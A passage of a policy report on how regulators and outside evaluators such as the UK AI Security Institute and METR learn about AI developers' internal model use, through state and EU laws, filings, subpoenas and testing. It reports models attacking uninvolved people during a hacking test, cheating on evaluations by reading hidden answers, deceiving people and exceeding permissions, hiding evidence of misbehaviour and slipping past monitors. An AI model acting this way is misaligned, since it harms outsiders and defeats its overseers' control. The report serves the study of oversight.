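SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes a specific claim in a safety document somewhat more credible than ordinary publicity, but false claims are still hard to catch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national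 model, but the law supports its point, since it provides no inspectors and no routine way to check a summary against the underlying records.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) copies much of California's wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will send their summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office must let only authorised staff read them, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

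Some small differences give New York more control. Under the amended text in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer needs the office's agreement to use a schedule other than quarterly. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. The office may pass the summaries on to other government bodies, whereas California's law expressly allows this only for incident and whistleblower reports. New York can also write new rules, including rules that require developers to publish more. Its yearly report, which starts in 2028, can cover anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could include general findings about internal use.

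The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A developer could argue that the law doesn't cover a model used only by its staff in San Francisco.

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, they must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

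The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor read unredacted documents. But the auditor checks compliance, so a developer that promises little in its framework can pass while monitoring little. The state receives the redacted report, so officials may not see everything the auditor saw.

| Law | Regular report on internal use | Deadline for incidents | What the public can read |
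|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | 15 days | Framework; yearly incident report from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | 72 hours | Framework; list of registered developers; yearly report from 2028 |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | 72 hours | Framework and redacted audit from 2028; yearly report from 2029 |
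| EU Code of Practice | Model Report, updated after material changes, if the AI Act covers the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Not the full Model Report |

All three states also require a public transparency report when a developer releases a new model. A developer doesn't have to write one for a model it never releases.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must disclose more specific information about internal use than any of the American laws require. Measure 7.1 requires them to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that describes how they have used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo,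 2026) also quotes Measure 7.3, which requires a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

It is less clear whether a company owes such a report for a model it only uses itself. Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires Model Reports when a company places a model "on the market". They conclude that for a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly receive the company's framework, which describes its processes in general terms, and reports of any serious incidents.

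Pistillo sets out the case that the Act does cover internal use. The argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which is a model combined with the software and tools it needs to do something. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, adds that when a company builds its own model into a system it puts into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model that edits code or runs experiments has to be connected to tools, so it is part of a system. On this reading, the developer must submit a Model Report once staff in the EU start using that system, even if no customer ever uses it.

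However, the same recital makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts testing before a system enters service and systems made solely for scientific research. Many internal models may also run only in the United States.

Pistillo answers part of the geographical objection. The Act also covers systems abroad if people use their output in the EU, for example when an internal model in California produces research that the company shares with staff in a European office. Kwon and Casper add that speeding up the development of a commercial product shouldn't count as purely scientific research. The exception for internal processes is harder to dismiss. Claude writes most of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, so the company could hardly call Claude as a whole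 inessential to its products. But it could call one experimental version inessential if staff could do the same work with another.

The argument is therefore strong for a model that engineers in a European office use every day to build a product, and much weaker for an experiment run only in San Francisco. Kwon and Casper also accept the argument from Recital 97, but that is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about what the AI Office receives. If an internal model counts as placed on the market under the recital, the AI Office should get the detailed report as well as the framework.

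### A model that stays inside for six months

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Suppose a developer now uses a new model in the same way from January to June. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the American and European rules, each of which could leave that use unreported.

One problem is unclear scope. California and New York require developers to have a procedure for reviewing safeguards before they use a model "extensively", but neither law defines the word. If 20 researchers try a model in January, 500 engineers use it by March, and it runs experiments overnight by May, the developer could reasonably date the start of extensive use to March or May. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would ban companies from deploying a model that doesn't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access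 to someone outside the company. The ban would not apply to this model until outsiders got access in June, or at all if the company kept it internal. The quarterly summaries in the state laws have less of this problem because they cover internal use whether or not it is extensive.

Kwon and Casper also object that the rules rely on assessments at fixed points, while an internal model can change every day. Suppose a developer assesses a model on 1 January and then improves it by 2% a week on some measure of capability. If its policy is to reassess the model only after a single change of more than 5%, no weekly change is large enough, yet after 26 weeks the model is 67% better than the one assessed (1.02²⁶ ≈ 1.67). If the developer instead had to compare each version with the last one assessed, it would have to reassess in the third week. The European code handles this better because it lists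 new tools and more computing power as possible reasons to update a Model Report. But under all these rules, the developer decides whether a change is large enough to matter.

The last gap is that officials may not know what to ask about. In April, New York's register would show them the developer's name but not the model's, and a summary might not mention the model. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and even the model's weights, but they would first have to know there was something to request. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

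They probably overstate this difficulty. Few companies can train such models, and after Mythos Preview and Model 2 an official can assume that each of them has an unreleased model. The official needs no inside knowledge to ask a company to name its most capable internal model and describe who uses it. Checking the answer is harder. Illinois's audits should help, but not before 2028.

### What a useful report would contain

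Because the laws leave so much open, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a guide to what developers should put in these reports. The guide, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is designed to satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules together, but it goes further than any of them requires.

Under one proposal, each developer would argue, with evidence, that its riskiest internal model is acceptably safe. The argument would cover both a model that does harm on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each, the developer would examine means, motive and opportunity.

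| | The model acts on its own | An employee misuses or steals it |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Can it do research, hack, or hide its reasoning? | How much more could a person do with it than with public models? |
| Motive | How does it behave when it seems that nobody is watching? | How does the company vet staff, and what violations has it recorded? |
| Opportunity | What can it access, and how well does monitoring work? | How many people have each level of access, and who checks what they do? |

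The guide is most specific about how much research AI is doing. It suggests that developers report how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, how their spending on running models for research compares with researchers' salaries, and what share of real engineering tasks in their own code a model can complete. It also suggests that developers who survey staff pay attention to how they word the questions and choose the respondents. A report like this would have been much more informative than the survey of 16 people behind Anthropic's February conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

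Delaney and colleagues also want developers to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and, if they leave out any kind of evidence on the list, to explain why. The second request addresses the problem in Dye's model, where outsiders can't tell a firm that is hiding bad results from one that has no results. If true, a statement such as "We did not run this test because the model cannot yet work alone for long enough" removes that doubt.

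The guide calls for a new report within 14 days whenever a new model or a serious incident undermines the previous argument, with quarterly reports as a backstop. If Anthropic had followed this rule when it opened Mythos Preview to staff, California would have received a report by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement.

Under one part of the standard, developers would have to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. Each release raises this baseline, so every model in a long series could pass even if the total risk had increased a great deal. The guide also leaves the company to write the report, and recommends putting everything about the threat from employees in a confidential annex for regulators, since a dishonest employee could learn from it how to avoid detection.

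### Securities filings, subpoenas and lawsuits

Laws that aren't specific to AI can also force companies to disclose information. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it has to file an S-1, which describes its business and risks, and investors can sue if the document misleads them. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and within days it said in its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

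The sentence in Anthropic's S-1 doesn't contradict the "not yet by a factor of 2" in its August risk report, because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. The public can learn from it that the company now expects AI to speed up its research enough to meet the threshold, but not when, by how much or on what evidence. Companies have a legal motive to overstate risks in an S-1, since investors are more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, because some investors will take faster research as good news. Even so, the sentence is public. If Anthropic reports to California every three months, it had probably sent the state about three summaries by then, all of them confidential.

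The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand documents that a company would not publish. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what staff wrote to each other. No state law currently provides as good a check. But the FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case, and it may be more interested in harm to consumers than in how a company does research.

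By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI directly how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers replied that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. If it does, the companies will have a reason to contest how far the Act applies to their internal activities, and the Commission may have to take a position on arguments like Pistillo's.

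Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents through discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant evidence. The documents that come out depend on what the case is about. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes suits by eight state attorneys general over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Lawyers in those cases have good reason to ask what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's safety, but much less reason to ask which unreleased models its researchers use. Courts can also keep commercially sensitive documents sealed.

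Governments therefore probably know more about internal use than they did a year ago. The public can't judge how much more, because it can't see how long a typical summary is or whether anyone with technical training reads it. California could clear up some of this without exposing trade secrets by publishing how many summaries it has received, from how many companies, and how many of those companies chose to report less often than every three months.

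## What testing before release reveals

Officials can ask to try a model to find out what it can do, so they don't have to rely on documents. Before a release, developers often share the new model with a government institute or a private evaluator, which sets it tasks and reports the results. In the United States and Britain, developers do this voluntarily.

### From the agreement to the report

Before testing in the United States, developers sign an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and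 OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name those models or give any results, so the public may never have heard of internal models that American officials know first-hand.

The US government has also kept its plans for further testing private. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills in August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for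 them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By November, staff at the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That raised concerns about whether the centre's findings would stay independent.

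The British tester is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It needs developers' consent to test their models. For a few weeks in autumn 2026, the Trump administration wanted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' latest models, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited a report in the Telegraph. The lack of a British test for a model from those weeks is therefore not a sign that its developer had something to hide.

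The developer also chooses which checkpoint to give outside testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given them both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. The choice can affect the result. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

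Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better at this task. If the two were equally good, the later one would still get at least six of their nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. But the later version also solved a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that no earlier model had solved, so some of the improvement is probably real. A score for "Mythos Preview" therefore means little unless the testers say which version they tested.

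Testers usually send requests through an interface (an API) to a model running on the developer's computers, as business customers do, rather than receiving a copy of it. The developer can give testers more access than customers get by switching off the filters that block dangerous requests, providing a "helpful only" version that rarely refuses, or letting them read the model's raw reasoning. With the filters off, testers measure what the model is able to do rather than how well the filters work. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI reported giving testers access up to the helpful-only level, with a cap on the number of requests. Of the three companies in that part of the survey, two reported outside tests, and neither said it had let testers retrain the model or examine its internal workings. The third, xAI, had commissioned no outside test before release.

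The longest test lasted more than two weeks at one of those two companies and more than three weeks at the other. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, a private evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

Finally, the developer may have a say in what the public reads of the tester's report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which require testers to get written approval before they publish. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay testers, but never makes payment depend on the result.

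The extracts treat as confidential the output of any model or snapshot that the public cannot use. One lets researchers publish results from the generally available version without approval, but not results from other versions, and lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Under these terms, a tester who found something alarming in a model that OpenAI used internally and never released would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public.

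### What recent tests found

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

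Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. But the institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A bank therefore can't use the result to estimate how likely the public version is to get into its systems.

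Irregular, a private security evaluator, also found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its results look less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on full attack scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On separate challenges that use real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39% at the "Hard" level, and neither model solved any at the higher "Elite" level.

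These results are consistent with the jump on Zero Energy from no successes to success on every attempt. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of an attack right. If its chance at each step rises from 70% to 97%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 3% to 74%. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump on a pass-or-fail test with many steps. Defenders should still take the jump seriously, because a successful attack does the same damage however gradually the model's skills improved.

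METR had more trouble getting a clear result when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the raw reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It sometimes found the expected answers in hidden files instead of solving the task.

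| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Its test was therefore inconclusive on whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, the question that matters most for internal use. METR still concluded that the model could not, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

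OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's text. METR says it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. There is no sign that OpenAI used that right here. But if a more reassuring report were published on the same terms without such a note, readers could not tell whether the developer had blocked any conclusions.

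### How Claude Mythos 5 behaved in a test

The UK institute learned more about a model's conduct from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 it was testing several models' hacking skills with safeguards off and a connection to the open internet. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant harmful code in a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

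During the attack, the model wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Researchers at the UK institute took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a sealed simulation.

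With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged when asked that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They concluded that the model was probably reasoning towards whatever would let it finish the task.

To find out how common this was, they gave eight models 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an uninvolved party in 60% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models tried in between 0.3% and 8% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

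GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fake, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real. The rates for Anthropic's newer models may be too low, because these models often suspected that someone was testing their behaviour. They may have become better behaved or just better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, so its 60% is the easiest of these figures to take at face value.

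According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute said its test conditions did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. Those conditions may be closer to how some staff use a model inside a company, on long tasks with weaker filters and more access. But the study covers only hacking challenges, and a developer's own controls might stop an attack that the institute's controls did not.

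### Before or after staff start using the model

A test can inform the decision to give staff a model only if it finishes before they get it. The Future of Life Institute asked five developers whether their outside tests came before or after broad internal use, and three answered. One had completed the tests before broad internal use and another had completed them afterwards. The third had completed only some beforehand, those on hacking, scheming (secretly working against the developer) and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). The question was only for companies that had reported outside tests, so the two that left it blank may have had none or may have preferred not to say.

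The dates for Mythos Preview show how hard it is for outsiders to test a model before staff use it widely. A three-week outside test ending on 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model, would have started on 17 March, after staff had been using it widely for 21 days. To finish before wide internal use began on 24 February, the test would have had to start on 3 February, before any version was ready for Anthropic's staff. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to make its staff wait. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using new models for capabilities research, which would leave time for a short outside test, but not for one as long as the longest in the 2025 survey.

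Outsiders can also wait months for results. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" hacking skills in Astra, which was then unreleased. A model with such skills could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal. The UK institute's Zero Energy results, which point the same way, came out almost four months later. British officials may have known sooner, but until then the public had only OpenAI's preliminary judgement.

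In an early account of its approach, the UK's AI Security Institute suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including during training if the model overtakes the best existing ones. It has since tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before the model's release. The institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* gives AI companies' internal use of models as one reason such tests matter.

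Testing earlier would help, but some behaviour takes longer to appear than any test lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws this lesson from Anthropic's 24-hour check, which missed the most worrying behaviour. The paper argues that companies should still test models first but rely mainly on introducing them in stages, monitoring them live and renewing permission for their use.

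### What a test can't measure

Even a perfectly timed test measures only what a model can do or tends to do in a test setting. It doesn't show who uses the model inside the company, for what, or under what supervision. Testers can learn a good deal about one of the four kinds of information that Charnock and colleagues want and a little about another, but they have to ask the company for the rest.

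| Kind of information | What testers can measure | What they have to ask the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the version they received can do | Whether staff have a stronger one |
| Usage | Nothing | Which teams use the model, how much and for what |
| Safety mitigations | Whether the filters they face are easy to get around | Whether staff face the same filters, and who monitors them |
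| Governance | Nothing | Who approved internal use and who can stop it |

METR asked OpenAI about internal use when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, updated answers to a questionnaire, and information about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents and that the company had shared them. The evaluation's most useful information about internal use came from these disclosures rather than from METR's tests.

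METR also explained that the reassurance might not last, because a future model that appears to misbehave much less could be better behaved or could have learned to avoid the monitors. METR wrote that testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which, so a traditional evaluation before release would not be enough.

The Mythos 5 study raises a similar doubt about monitoring. Drawing on Anthropic's own analysis of a comparable incident inside the company, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged it, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A tester with access only to the model could have discovered the misleading reasoning, but could not have determined whether it would get past Anthropic's monitor.

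Outsiders can sometimes learn more about supervision from a questionnaire than from testing. The Future of Life Institute also asked developers what they required before broad internal use of a model. One replied that it had no formal risk management requirements for this, while another said it made the same effort for internal use as for external release. Only one company reported logging everything staff send to a model and everything the model produces, and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. Nobody checked the companies' answers, but they cover practices that hacking tests don't measure.

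### The case against testing only the final version

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught recent incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, because they arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons why such tests fall short. First, some of the worst dangers may arise during internal use, long before release, as METR argued in 2025. Second, many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

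Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion, since in November it announced a four-month pilot of such access at OpenAI. But its point about timing doesn't depend on its motives. If a model breaks out of a training environment in March, testing the finished version in June is too late to prevent it.

Its claim that models can recognise tests is also well supported, at least for some models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in the UK simulations is one piece of evidence. Evaluators with deeper access might avoid the problem by watching real work instead of staged tasks.

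Apollo's argument is a weaker reason to expect late tests to reveal nothing. Mythos 5 was a finished model when it attacked a real software project in the UK test, and Anthropic has disclosed a similar episode during one of its own evaluations. Outsiders can therefore find in a released model some of the tendencies that cause trouble inside a company. By then it is too late to protect anyone from that model's internal use, but outsiders will know what to look for in the next model.

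Outside tests also provide evidence that a company can't easily produce on its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that outsiders bring independence and may have expertise in classified subjects that developers lack. A government laboratory can check whether a model gives useful advice about a weapon without telling the company the right answer. An outside tester can also give rival companies' models the same task. On The Last Ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Outsiders could not have made that comparison from the two companies' private benchmarks.

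Test results can be useful even to people not interested in what happens inside AI companies. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

Testing a released model shows the minimum that a developer's best internal model can do. OpenAI's staff can use GPT-6.2 Astra, the model the UK institute tested, so the best model inside the company is at least as good at breaking into networks. Outsiders would have to ask OpenAI how much better it is and whether any member of staff can run it with the safeguards off.

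## Whole-company assessments by outside evaluators

To find out how a company uses its models and who supervises them, an evaluator has to examine the company as well as the models. METR did this twice in 2026. In February and March it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and from August to October it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

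### Starting from a date instead of a product

An assessment of a whole company can begin on any date, while a pre-release test begins when a developer has a model to launch. The evaluator asks which models staff are using at that point, how capable the best of them is, what work it does and how the company supervises it. Anthropic did not plan to release its Model 2, so pre-release tests would never have covered it, but a company assessment would if staff were using the model when the evaluator arrived.

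In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR called regular assessments of a company "much more promising" for judging the risk from misaligned models than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. It organised its four-company pilot around means, motive and opportunity, which are also the headings in the IAPS guide to regulatory reports. An agent needs all three to do serious harm on its own initiative, so an evaluator who is confident that one is missing can set an upper bound on the risk estimate even if the other two are uncertain. METR says the pilot's wide range of evidence and deep access let it state such a bound without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

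METR has since written guidance for further assessments, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which divides the work into alignment, control and AI R&D acceleration. For alignment, evaluators analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing signs of worse problems. For control, they ask whether internal agents could get away with serious harm. The pilot mostly concerned alignment and control, while the later study of Anthropic was about acceleration. METR wants such work to inform both company risk management and government risk tracking, according to its *November 2025 progress report*.

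Scheduled assessments still leave long gaps. The pilot covered the 28 days from 16 February to 16 March, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. If the next assessment starts nine months after the first, METR will have covered about one day in ten of that period. Companies can describe what happened in between, but the evaluator then depends on their records. A permanent presence would help more. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

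### The four-company pilot

Each company gave METR access to its best internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how quickly its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The public report came out on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended.

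Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February, in the second week of that period. An evaluator with this kind of access could have known about the model a month before the public did. But the public report didn't come out until May, and by then the strongest models inside the companies may have been newer ones.

METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges to judge what internal agents could do. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete versions of the task that would take people weeks. METR compared such results with what the companies said about their own use of AI and with public information about how models perform in ordinary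 work.

METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work inside the companies. When progress was easy to check, as in making a program run faster or finding flaws in it, they could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. It is therefore risky to estimate an agent's value to a research team from its coding scores. Research also involves decisions, such as which experiments to run over the next six months, that nobody can check in minutes the way a computer can check a rewritten program.

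To assess agents' motives, METR used published incidents, incidents the companies had reported privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It found that agents working on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

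Hearing of no serious incidents is stronger evidence that none happened if the evaluator would probably have heard of one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious incident has happened. If newspaper readers learn of 20% of such incidents, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to 44%. If an evaluator with access to company reports learns of 90%, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to 9%. The 9% estimate holds only if the companies notice their incidents and report them candidly, and METR could not guarantee either.

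METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small groups of agents that ran without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those groups very hard to stop. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months, so the finding is a poor guide to the models that companies use now.

The conclusion is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and METR did not give it a probability. It also describes the four companies together. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so readers can't tell whether the risk was about the same at each company or much higher at one. A regulator could use the report as a reason to ask all four about their internal agents, but not to decide which to ask first.

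### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The later assessment covered one company and addressed a narrower question. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR, a non-profit funded by donations, took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

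The most detailed public summary of the figures is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, a week after the work ended, so they were much more current than the pilot's.

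According to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR measures of pretraining and of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, along with the computing power used for each. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for internal models, its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Its main estimate therefore relies on data from Anthropic. METR could analyse the data independently and question the staff who knew the data best. This is a much better check than a public reader can make, but less thorough than rerunning the tests on every model.

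### From benchmark scores to "1.9 times"

METR's main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models fail almost everything on a hard one and later models get almost everything right on an easy one. An index can join benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. The usual method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

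score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as models become more capable. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, these values can be used to compare an old model with a new one even if the two have no benchmark in common.

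METR estimates that the capability of Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before that date, it would have risen by 19 points a year afterwards. By that estimate, the company's models improved about as much in the year to October 2026 as they would have in two years at the old pace.

The old pace is the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra describes it as the pace over the previous twelve months, and Chan and Huamani also compare the present with a year earlier. The choice of period can change the answer, and METR warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate in the example were 12 points a year instead of 10, the same recent growth would be only 1.6 times that rate.

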